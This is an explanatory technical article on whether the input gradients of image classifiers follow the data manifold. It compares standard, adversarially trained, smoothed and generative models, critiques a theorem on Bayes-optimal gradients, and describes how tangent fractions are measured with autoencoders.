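# Do the input gradients of neural networks follow the data manifold? Standard, robust and generative models compared

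## What are input gradients, and what does it mean for them to follow the data?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "solar dish". Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of those numbers with respect to every pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which that number rises as the pixel gets brighter, and the whole vector can be displayed as a picture of the same size as the original. Of all very small changes of a given size to the pixel values, a step along the gradient raises the number most.

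Researchers compute input gradients to explain single decisions and to build pictures that fool a classifier. The gradient usually looks like static in a classifier trained in the ordinary way, but it often shows the object's edges and outlines in one trained to withstand small changes to the picture. Real photographs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and one explanation for the difference is that the meaningful-looking gradients point along this sheet while the noisy ones point out of it.

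### Logits, probabilities and the loss

For a picture $x$, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Training compares these probabilities with the correct label $y$ using a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$. The cross-entropy is zero when the network gives the correct class probability one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

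Logit, log-probability and loss each have an input gradient, and the three are related by

$$\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x z_c(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x z_j(x),\qquad \nabla_x L(x,y)=-\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

A picture with two pixels is enough to show how the gradients of a logit, a log-probability and the loss differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of the left and right pixels, let the classes be "bright" and "dark", and let the logits be $z_{\text{bright}}=3x_1-x_2$ and $z_{\text{dark}}=2+x_1-3x_2$. For the mid-grey picture $(0.5,\,0.5)$, both logits equal 1, so each class has probability one half. The gradient of the "bright" logit is $(3,-1)$, which points toward brightening the left pixel and darkening the right one. The gradient of the log-probability of "bright" is $(3,-1)-\tfrac12(3,-1)-\tfrac12(1,-3)=(1,1)$, which points toward brightening both. If "bright" is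 the correct label, the gradient of the loss is $(-1,-1)$.

The classifier's logit gradient and log-probability gradient at the same picture point in quite different directions because both logits contain the term $2x_1-2x_2$, and softmax cancels whatever all the logits have in common. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, note that shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves a typical classifier's probabilities unchanged. However, the shift does change the logit gradients if it varies from picture to picture. Any statement about "the gradient" therefore needs to specify which output is being differentiated.

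### The data manifold

Suppose now that both pixels have the same brightness in every real two-pixel picture. Real pictures then lie on the diagonal line $x_1=x_2$ in the plane of possible pictures. From $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the direction $(1,1)$ stays on the line and $(1,-1)$ leaves it at a right angle. The log-probability gradient in the example points along the line, so it follows the data exactly. The logit gradient $(3,-1)$ is the sum of $(1,1)$, which points along the line, and $(2,-2)$, which is perpendicular to it and twice as long.

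Many researchers assume that natural images, although each consists of thousands of numbers, lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. If the space of all inputs has $d$ dimensions and the manifold has $k$, then near any one image the manifold looks like a flat $k$-dimensional piece, the tangent space. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the tangent space as the set of directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. Slanting a handwritten digit slightly or thickening its stroke is such a step. The remaining $d-k$ dimensions are normal directions, perpendicular to the manifold, and a step along them produces something that no longer looks like a natural image. Speckling the background with grey dots is mostly a step of this kind.

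A random direction is almost entirely normal to the manifold. If we choose $d$ perpendicular axes at an image so that the first $k$ span the tangent space, then by symmetry each axis holds on average $1/d$ of a random direction's squared length. The tangent axes together hold $k/d$, so the tangent part has about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the full length. Bordt and colleagues built a set of digit images with $d=1024$ pixels from codes of only $k=10$ numbers, which gives $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx 0.1$. When they enlarged the same digits to $256\times256$ pixels, this ratio fell to 0.012. A gradient's tangent fraction, the length of its tangent part divided by its full length, is therefore evidence of a relation to the data only if it exceeds $\sqrt{k/d}$. For real photographs nobody knows the manifold exactly, so $k$ and the tangent space are estimates.

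### Standard and robust training

Standard training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on clean labelled data small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Networks trained like this are accurate but brittle. An attacker can change a correctly classified picture slightly in the direction of the loss's input gradient to produce an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. Robust training here means any method that penalises changes in output under small changes in input, and three such methods matter for what follows.

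Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is a search for the perturbation $\delta$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss on this picture. In practice the trainer approximates it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step along the input gradient of the loss and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the allowed distance. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture.

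Training on noisy inputs replaces the worst perturbation with a random one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[L(x+\varepsilon,y;\theta)\big]$$

Training with noise is often combined with randomized smoothing, which also adds noise at prediction time and returns the average output over many noisy copies of the input, $\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f(x+\varepsilon)]$. Smoothing is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a classifier does well under Gaussian noise, the answer of its smoothed version cannot change within a certain distance of the image.

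A gradient penalty goes straight for the quantity that attackers exploit:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\|_2^2\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this penalty as a defence and traced it to a 1992 proposal by Drucker and Le Cun, who called it double backpropagation. Some later work penalises the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss.

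These penalties treat all directions in pixel space alike, whether or not they lie along the manifold. If robust training does turn gradients toward the data, the penalty alone can't explain it.

### Score, energy and the ideal classifier

Some networks model the pictures themselves rather than their labels, which gives a more direct reason to expect their gradients to follow the data. The score of a probability density $p(x)$ is $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which points in the direction in which the density increases (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, learn to estimate the score. An energy-based model is a network with a single output $E(x)$, the energy, that defines a density $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$, so likely pictures have low energy. The constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is usually impossible to compute,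 but it does not depend on $x$, so the score is $-\nabla_x E(x)$. A network that outputs a score directly need not correspond to any density, which *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) gives as a reason to prefer energies for probabilistic reasoning.

The Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the picture. When all classes are equally common, this probability is $p(y\mid x)=p(x\mid y)/\sum_j p(x\mid j)$, where $p(x\mid j)$ is the true density of pictures in class $j$. We don't know these densities for photographs, so the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier is a theoretical standard for the gradients of other classifiers.

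### From noisy maps to "perceptually aligned gradients"

Interest in input gradients grew out of attempts to explain classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from the linear case, where a class's logit is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $x_0$ the logit is approximately linear, $z_c(x)\approx w^\top x+b$, where $w$ is the input gradient of the logit at $x_0$. They plotted the absolute values of $w$ as a "saliency map", which takes one backward pass through the network. They used logits rather than probabilities because lowering the logits of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability.

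The gradient maps roughly picked out the object but were full of speckle. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows one for a photograph of a gazelle, with bright pixels scattered across the frame. Those pixels may have mattered to the network, or the derivative may fluctuate so much under changes to the image too small for a person to notice that its value at any one point means little. *SmoothGrad* leaves both possibilities open, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether such noise encodes features of the model or comes from the method.

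Researchers then found evidence that the training method matters. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported that networks trained with a gradient penalty had more interpretable gradients on images of digits and characters. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss for standard and adversarially trained networks on digits, small colour photographs and a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients for display. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks showed patterns that matched edges and other visible features. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments only exploratory.

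They also changed images much more than any attack would, up to a distance of 40 on their ImageNet subset for networks trained to resist perturbations of length 1. The result was a noisy version of the original with a standard network, but often looked like a member of another class with a robust one. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to a class, then repeatedly followed the input gradient in the direction that lowers the loss for that class.

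The name "perceptually aligned gradients" also dates from 2019. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) repeated the experiment with a network made robust by randomized smoothing, without adversarial training in their main tests. Changing an image to increase the smoothed logit of a target class again produced pictures that resembled the class. They took this as support for the conjecture that robust classifiers in general may have such gradients, not only adversarially trained ones. They credit the conjecture to earlier papers, including those of Tsipras and colleagues and Santurkar and colleagues.

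### Three phenomena under one name

"Perceptually aligned gradients" now covers several things, which Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, took care to separate.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, call gradients perceptually aligned when a single gradient, displayed as a picture, highlights features that people recognise as relevant. This judgement depends on how the gradient is displayed. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels with extreme values can leave a gradient map almost entirely black unless they are capped, and that multiplying a map by the original picture, as some methods do, can add the picture's edges to a map that has none. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, cautions that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rest mostly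 on visualisations.

Kaur and colleagues used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" to describe image synthesis, which changes an image step by step along a classifier's input gradient. The final image depends on gradients at many points, most of them far from any real photograph. These final images are recognisable but often not quite natural. One synthesised "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Numerical scores are mixed too. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues beat BigGAN, then a leading generator, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards pictures that another classifier labels with confidence. They did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better), which compares generated pictures with real ones statistically. They attribute their high Inception Score to the pictures being in effect adversarial examples, which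 tend to carry over to other classifiers.

The sharpening of maps by averaging needs no special training at all. SmoothGrad takes a finished network, adds noise to $n$ copies of a picture and averages the gradients:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x z_c(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. About 50 copies, with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, gave visibly cleaner maps on an ImageNet classifier. The average of the gradients estimates the gradient of the network's average output over the noise, so a SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network estimates the plain gradient of its smoothed version. Kaur and colleagues used the same average, with 20 copies, for each step of their image synthesis.

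The claim that a gradient lies in the tangent space is distinct from all of these. It concerns an infinitely small step from one real image, and testing it requires an estimate of the manifold but no human judge. Bordt and colleagues point out that the tangent part of any vector looks structured, even when it has nothing to do with the decision. For example, the direction that slants a handwritten 3 is tangent and looks orderly, but it doesn't affect whether the digit is a 3. Recent papers nevertheless conflate tangency with perceptual alignment. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) credits adversarially trained networks with "perceptually aligned, manifold-conforming gradients", and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) steers an image generator with such a network because of how its gradients look to people. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that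 gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, the part of the data's variation that carries information about the label.

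## Where would the gradients of an ideal classifier point?

Srinivas and colleagues base their hypothesis on a theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose gradients, they argue, always lie on the signal manifold. If they are right, the noise in ordinary gradient maps is a defect that better training should remove. But if even the best classifier's gradients sometimes point off the manifold, a low tangent fraction may be correct for the problem at hand.

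### The ideal gradient is a difference of scores

Write $s_j(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j)$ for the score of class $j$, the direction in which pictures of that class become more common. When all classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal log-probability is

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)-\log\sum_j p(x\mid j).$$

The gradient of the first term is $s_y(x)$. The gradient of the second is $\sum_j p(x\mid j)\,s_j(x)$ divided by $\sum_j p(x\mid j)$, and dividing each density by their sum gives exactly the class probability $p(j\mid x)$. Therefore

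$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=s_y(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,s_j(x).$$

The ideal gradient is the score of one class minus the probability-weighted average of all the class scores. This is the softmax identity with log-densities in place of logits, and again whatever the classes have in common drops out. Unequal class frequencies change the weights but not the formula.

With two classes, "+" and "−", the log-odds, $\log\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)}$, are easier to work with. They equal the difference of the two logits, and their gradient is $s_+(x)-s_-(x)$. The gradient of $\log p(+\mid x)$ is the same vector multiplied by $p(-\mid x)$, so it has the same direction and shrinks as the classifier becomes certain of "+". A single logit has no ideal gradient, because the true probabilities fix the logits only up to a shared term that can vary with $x$.

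If images lie exactly on a thin surface, every class has density zero everywhere else, so the ideal classifier has no defined output off the surface and no gradient in directions that leave it. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a little noise to the data, which spreads some probability over the whole space. This is reasonable because real photographs already contain sensor noise, but the direction of the ideal classifier's gradients then depends on how the noise spreads each class around the manifold.

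A trained classifier can have nearly ideal probabilities without having nearly ideal gradients. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) constructs a sequence of classifiers whose probabilities converge to the true ones but whose gradients do not converge to the ideal gradient.

### Close to a thin manifold, every score points back at it

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, work out the score of data that lie on a smooth manifold and then receive Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$. With $\Pi(x)$ for the point of the manifold nearest to $x$, and $p_0$ for the density of the data along the manifold, they prove that

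$$s(x)=-\frac{x-\Pi(x)}{\sigma^2}+\nabla_x\log p_0(\Pi(x))+\nabla_x H(x)+O(\sigma^2).$$

The leading term points straight back to the manifold and grows without limit as the noise shrinks. The next term is tangent to the manifold and points toward denser data. The function $H$ combines the effects of the manifold's curvature and of the way diffusion models shrink an image as they add noise, and it does not depend on $p_0$. The proof relies on the important condition that $p_0$ is positive everywhere on the manifold.

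The pull is very large for images. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d-k$ normal directions moves a point about $\sigma\sqrt{d-k}$ away from the manifold, so the pull has length about $\sqrt{d-k}/\sigma$. For the digit images of Bordt and colleagues, with 1,024 pixels and a 10-dimensional manifold, noise of 0.1 per pixel gives a pull of about 318. The tangent term stays bounded as the noise shrinks.

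Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved the corresponding limit, that the ratio of the score's tangent part to its normal part goes to zero as the noise does. They then used this to estimate the dimension of manifolds. They trained diffusion models on data of known dimension, collected many scores around one data point, and counted the directions in which these scores had almost no component. The counts were 11 and 51 for spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, so the effect also appears in the scores that networks learn.

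*When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) separates the log-density in the same way. Its leading-order term depends only on the distance to the manifold, so it is the same for any two distributions on the same manifold.

The gradient of a class score on its own is nearly perpendicular to the data manifold, except at points exactly on the manifold, where the pull toward it is zero.

### Why the pull can cancel

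The classifier's gradient is a difference of scores, however, and the pull may be the same in all of them. Bordt and colleagues assume that the density of each class is a product of two factors,

$$p(x\mid i)=g\big(\|x-\Pi(x)\|\big)\;p_{\mathcal M}(\Pi(x)\mid i),$$

where $g$ describes how the density falls off with distance from the manifold and $p_{\mathcal M}$ is the density of class $i$ along it. The fall-off $g$ has no index $i$: it is the same for every class. Dividing by the overall density $p(x)$, which contains the same factor, removes it:

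$$\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x)}=\frac{p_{\mathcal M}(\Pi(x)\mid i)}{p_{\mathcal M}(\Pi(x))}.$$

The ratio on the right-hand side depends on $x$ only through the nearest point on the manifold. A small step normal to the manifold doesn't change that point, so the ratio stays the same and its gradient is tangent to the manifold. Bordt and colleagues propose that a classifier's logits should match this ratio. When the classes are equally common, the ratio is proportional to the Bayes-optimal probability, so their argument also gives the direction of the ideal gradient.

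They describe the product form as a simplifying assumption, but the expansion by Huang and colleagues leads to the same place without it. If two classes live on the same manifold and receive the same noise, the pulls are identical and so are the curvature terms, and the difference of scores is

$$s_i(x)-s_j(x)=\nabla_x\log\frac{p_i(\Pi(x))}{p_j(\Pi(x))}+O(\sigma^2),$$

which is tangent apart from a remainder that vanishes with the noise.

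An example in the plane has numbers small enough to check by hand. Let the manifold be the horizontal axis. Pictures of the positive class have $x_1$ normally distributed around $+1$ with variance 1, those of the negative class around $-1$ with variance 1, and both have $x_2$ normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 0.1, the thickness of the data. The score of a normal distribution is the distance back to the centre divided by the variance, coordinate by coordinate. At the point $(0.5,\,0.05)$ this gives

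$$s_+=\Big(\tfrac{1-0.5}{1},\ \tfrac{-0.05}{0.01}\Big)=(0.5,\,-5),\qquad s_-=(-1.5,\,-5),\qquad s_+-s_-=(2,\,0).$$

The positive class's score has a normal component ten times as large as its component along the axis, and its tangent fraction is about 0.1. The log-odds gradient has a tangent fraction of exactly 1.

A small difference between the classes across the axis breaks this cancellation. If the positive class sits at $x_2=0.01$ and the negative class at $-0.01$, the classes are still a hundred times further apart along the axis than across it, but the normal part of the log-odds gradient is $0.02/0.01=2$, the same length as the tangent part. Dividing by the small variance amplifies the small difference between the classes, and the ideal classifier is right to use that difference.

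### Classes of different thickness

Now put both classes back at height zero and give the negative class a thickness of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Its score at $(0.5,\,0.05)$ becomes $(-1.5,\,-0.05/0.04)=(-1.5,\,-1.25)$, and the log-odds gradient becomes

$$(0.5,\,-5)-(-1.5,\,-1.25)=(2,\,-3.75).$$

The tangent fraction has dropped from 1 to 0.47 because distance from the axis is now evidence about the label. A point far from the axis more probably belongs to the thicker class. The log-odds at the point are about 1.6 in favour of the positive class. Bringing them to zero takes a move of 0.80 along the axis but only 0.16 away from it, so an attacker can fool even a perfect classifier with a smaller change by leaving the manifold than by moving along it.

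Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, proved more generally that if one class is arbitrarily thin in some direction and the other is not, almost every point of the thin class lies arbitrarily close to the optimal decision boundary. They also fitted each class of a set of faces or digits with a mixture of flat Gaussian sheets and drew new images from the fitted mixtures, so they knew the true densities and the Bayes-optimal classifier exactly. When all the sheets had the same small noise, changing the ideal classifier's output from "male" to "female" took an average perturbation of length 3.3, which visibly changed the face. When they added one outlying component with much larger noise to each class, a perturbation of 0.9 was enough, and changes shorter than 1.5 are almost invisible on these faces.

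So adversarial examples, and the off-manifold gradients that lead to them, do not by themselves prove that a classifier has learned badly, because they can also result from the data. It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, since Richardson and Weiss deliberately built the asymmetry into these images.

### Classes on separate manifolds

Equal thickness is not enough either. Let the positive class lie along the line $x_2=+1$ and the negative class along $x_2=-1$, both with thickness 0.1 and with the same distribution of $x_1$. The horizontal parts of the scores now cancel, and the log-odds gradient at every point is

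$$s_+-s_-=\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1-x_2}{0.01}-\tfrac{-1-x_2}{0.01}\Big)=(0,\,200).$$

Each line's tangent is horizontal and the ideal gradient is vertical. The gradient's tangent fraction is therefore 0, lower than a random direction's, even though the classifier is perfect and the gradient contains no noise.

The same thing happens with curved sheets in many dimensions. Subtracting the two pulls in the expansion by Huang and colleagues leaves, at leading order,

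$$s_+(x)-s_-(x)\approx\frac{\Pi_+(x)-\Pi_-(x)}{\sigma^2},$$

the vector from the nearest point of one class's manifold to the nearest point of the other's. Richardson and Weiss reach the matching decision rule for flat sheets: as the noise vanishes, the ideal classifier assigns a picture to whichever sheet is closer. If the sheets are parallel, the gradient is perpendicular to both; if they meet at an angle, it can have some tangent part. A person might well find such a gradient meaningful, since it shows what separates the picture from the closest member of the other class. Hence a gradient can be perceptually aligned and have a tangent fraction near zero.

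Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that real image classes are more like two separate lines than two regions of one manifold. A generator that turns random noise into pictures through one continuous network cannot produce a set that falls into separate pieces. If the classes are separate pieces, training one generator per class should therefore work better than training a single generator of the same design on all the pictures. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 19.1 with a single generator to 13.5 with one generator per digit, given the same computing budget. Splitting the pictures at random gave 23.7, so the improvement did not come from the extra networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, splitting by class made the results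 worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of pictures per class. They also estimated the dimension of each class and found that it varied widely within every collection they tried except one of house numbers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites this work as the evidence for separate manifolds.

This indirect evidence suggests that classes are disconnected, but the share of the ideal gradient that is normal to the manifold depends on how far apart the classes are compared with their thickness, and in which directions. Nobody has measured that for photographs. A single manifold shared by all classes, each with positive density everywhere on it, seems a poor description of digits, because no path from a 2 to an 8 passes only through good digits.

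### The signal manifold theorem

Srinivas and colleagues nevertheless state, without any such condition, that the input gradients of Bayes-optimal classifiers lie on the signal manifold. They define the signal pixel by pixel, using a mask $m(x)$ of zeros and ones for each picture $x$. The pixels that the mask hides form the distractor, and their distribution must be the same for every class. Among all masks that meet this requirement, $m^*$ keeps the fewest pixels, and the pixels it keeps are the signal. In a set of cats and dogs photographed against backgrounds unrelated to the animal, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

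The proof has three steps.

1. The ideal gradient is $s_y(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,s_j(x)$, a linear combination of class scores.
2. Every class score is tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the class densities are what define the manifold. A linear combination of tangent vectors is tangent, so the ideal gradient is tangent too.
3. Since the distractor does not depend on the label, all class scores have the same values $d(x)$ on the distractor pixels. On those pixels the ideal gradient is $d(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,d(x)=0$, and only the signal remains.

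Step 2 is false for most points. In the plane example, the class score at $(0.5,\,0.05)$ is $(0.5,\,-5)$, which is almost entirely normal, and the results of Huang and colleagues and of Stanczuk and colleagues show that this is typical near any thin manifold. Restricting step 2 to points exactly on the manifold, where the pull is zero, works if all classes share the manifold, but not if they lie on parallel lines. At a point on the upper line, the score of the positive class is tangent, but the score of the negative class has a normal part of $-200$. The conclusion of step 2 can still hold when the pulls cancel, but then it holds because the class densities fall off in the same way around a shared manifold, and the theorem needs to assume this.

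Step 3 does not hold in general. Even if the distractor pixels, taken alone, have the same distribution in every class, the class score on them can differ between classes when distractor and signal are correlated, because the score is a derivative of the joint density of all the pixels. Step 3 does give the right answer on the horizontal lines, where $x_1$ is the distractor, $x_2$ is the signal, and the gradient $(0,\,200)$ is zero on $x_1$. (It is odd to say that this gradient lies "on" the signal manifold, because the signal takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$, and two points have no tangent directions.)

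Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse such a case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, though they do not discuss the theorem. The label $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One pixel is the label plus interference, $x_1=z+\eta$, and the other is the interference alone, $x_2=\eta$. The second pixel has the same distribution in both classes, so it is the distractor by the mask definition. But $x_1-x_2=z$, so the ideal classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first. Its gradient points along $(1,\,-1)$ and is as large on the distractor as on the signal. Wilming and colleagues call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor.

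The effect occurs even when the interference is imperfect. If the noise has unit variance in both pixels and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the log-odds gradient is about $(5.6,\,-4.4)$, whereas step 3 predicts zero for the second entry.

This is the parallel-lines example turned by 45 degrees. The pictures lie on the lines $x_1-x_2=+1$ and $x_1-x_2=-1$, which both run in the direction $(1,\,1)$, and the ideal gradient is again perpendicular to them. Step 3 gave the right answer in the earlier example only because the lines were parallel to a pixel axis. It requires that the distractor pixels add no information about the label once the signal pixels are known.

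Photographs probably break this condition often. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the subject as possible suppressors. If two kinds of animal differ in the brightness of their fur, a patch of wall behind the animal can't distinguish them by itself. But it shows how bright the lamp was, so a perfect classifier would use it to correct the fur's measured brightness. The gradient of its score for the brighter-furred animal would be negative on the wall. Srinivas and colleagues also argue that in a linear model trained on squared error, a pixel uncorrelated with the label must get weight zero. The weights $(1,\,-1)$ are a counterexample to this claim too, since they fit the label exactly.

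Srinivas and colleagues point out that the mask definition finds no distractor in some problems. In MNIST, every part of the digit helps to predict the label and the background is zero. The same problem arises in large collections of diverse classes. If a dataset mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, the background reveals a lot about the class, and no mask leaves a remainder that is independent of the label. In both cases the whole image is signal, so the signal manifold is the data manifold and step 3 adds nothing. The theorem then reduces to the claim that ideal gradients are tangent to the data manifold, which rests on step 2 alone. For MNIST, measurements by Brown and colleagues suggest that the classes don't even share a manifold. Most experiments on photographs fall into the second case, since they use large collections of diverse classes.

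Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a definition based on subspaces instead of pixels would avoid these gaps, but leave it to future work. Such a definition would partly help with suppressors. In the example by Wilming and colleagues, the interference moves a picture along $(1,\,1)$. The ideal gradient $(1,\,-1)$ is perpendicular to that, so the classifier ignores movement in the distractor's direction. But the label moves a picture along $(1,\,0)$, and the gradient does not point that way. For linear models, a known correction, which Wilming and colleagues also test, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. This recovers the direction in which the label moves the picture and gives the suppressor an importance of exactly zero.

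## How is alignment with the data manifold measured?

In the two-pixel examples the manifold was a known line, so one subtraction was enough to split a gradient into tangent and normal parts. For photographs the manifold is unknown, and researchers have to approximate it before they can split the gradient. They usually do this with an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder $E$ compresses an image of $d$ pixel values into a code $z$ of $k$ numbers, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. The two networks are trained together to make $D(E(x))$ resemble the original image $x$. The images that the decoder can produce form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, which researchers use as the approximate manifold.

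### From a decoder to a tangent fraction

The measurement at one image has four steps.

1. Encode the image and compute the decoder's Jacobian $J$ at the resulting code. This matrix has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and its $j$-th column holds the rate at which every pixel changes as the $j$-th code number grows. If the columns are linearly independent, they span the tangent space of the decoder's surface.
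2. Replace the columns by perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space. The singular value decomposition $J=U\Sigma V^\top$ supplies them as the first $k$ columns of $U$, written $U_k$.
3. Project the gradient $g$ onto that space: $Pg=U_kU_k^\top g$.
4. Divide the lengths: $t=\|Pg\|/\|g\|$.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for face-recognition networks. It describes $t$ as the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection, which gives the same value because $g^\top Pg=\|Pg\|^2$.

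The second step is needed because, as Peng and colleagues point out, $JJ^\top$ is an orthogonal projection only if the columns of $J$ are already perpendicular and of length 1. Skipping this step gives $JJ^\top g$, which also lies in the tangent space and which the chain rule produces without extra work whenever someone improves a code by gradient descent. Take three pixels and two code numbers, with columns $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and let the gradient be $(1,2,2)$, which has length 3. The true projection is $(1,2,0)$, so $t=0.75$. The shortcut gives $(9,2,0)$, which is three times as long as the gradient. Using the cosine between the gradient and this vector instead of the ratio of lengths gives 0.47, which is a possible value of $t$ but still wrong. The error comes from the decoder's scale, because directions in which it reacts strongly count for more.

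The singular value decomposition has the opposite bias because it gives every direction equal weight, even one from a code number that the decoder nearly ignores. Such a direction may be little more than numerical noise.

The computation also takes a lot of time and memory. The code of Bordt and colleagues computes the Jacobian with one backward pass per pixel value, so a $224\times224$ colour image would need 150,528 passes. Peng and colleagues needed about 30 gigabytes to store the tangent spaces of about 2,700 small face images, so they restricted this part of their work to 100 of the 1,000 people in their dataset.

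### What a random direction scores

The baseline $\sqrt{k/d}$ differs so much between experiments that an alignment score of, say, 0.3 can't be interpreted without it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The datasets of Bordt and colleagues give the following baseline values.

| Images | Code size $k$ | Pixel values $d$ | $\sqrt{k/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 32×32 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
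| The same digits, enlarged to 256×256 | 10 | 65,536 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 |
| Photographs of the retina | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 |

A tangent fraction of 0.3 is three times the chance level for the small digits but below it for the X-rays. When $k=d$, the tangent space is the whole space, so every vector has a tangent fraction of 1.

For the X-ray row, Bordt and colleagues state a baseline of 0.20, but the dimensions they list give about 0.35. The stated value would be correct if each grey X-ray had been copied into three colour channels, which would triple $d$. The tangent fractions they plot for the X-rays run from roughly 0.15 to 0.40. Much of that range is above chance if the baseline is 0.20, but most of it is below chance if the baseline is 0.35.

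A random vector's tangent fraction also varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the small digits. A value of 0.12 for one image is therefore not evidence of alignment, but an average of 0.12 over thousands of images would be.

A harder problem is that $\sqrt{k/d}$ describes a vector whose pixels vary independently, while a gradient's pixels can be correlated even when the gradient has nothing to do with the data. For the enlarged digits, the decoder ends with a fixed enlargement step, so every tangent vector is an enlarged $32\times32$ pattern. Pure noise enlarged in the same way lies in the 1,024-dimensional space of enlarged patterns, of which the tangent space occupies 10 dimensions, so it scores about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx0.1$. That is eight times the official baseline of 0.012, even though the noise is unrelated to the digits. A stricter control would compare each gradient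 with random vectors of the same smoothness.

### Squared lengths and small perturbations

Srinivas and colleagues report the part that is left over after projection, and they square it:

$$\rho=\frac{\|g-Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2}=1-t^2.$$

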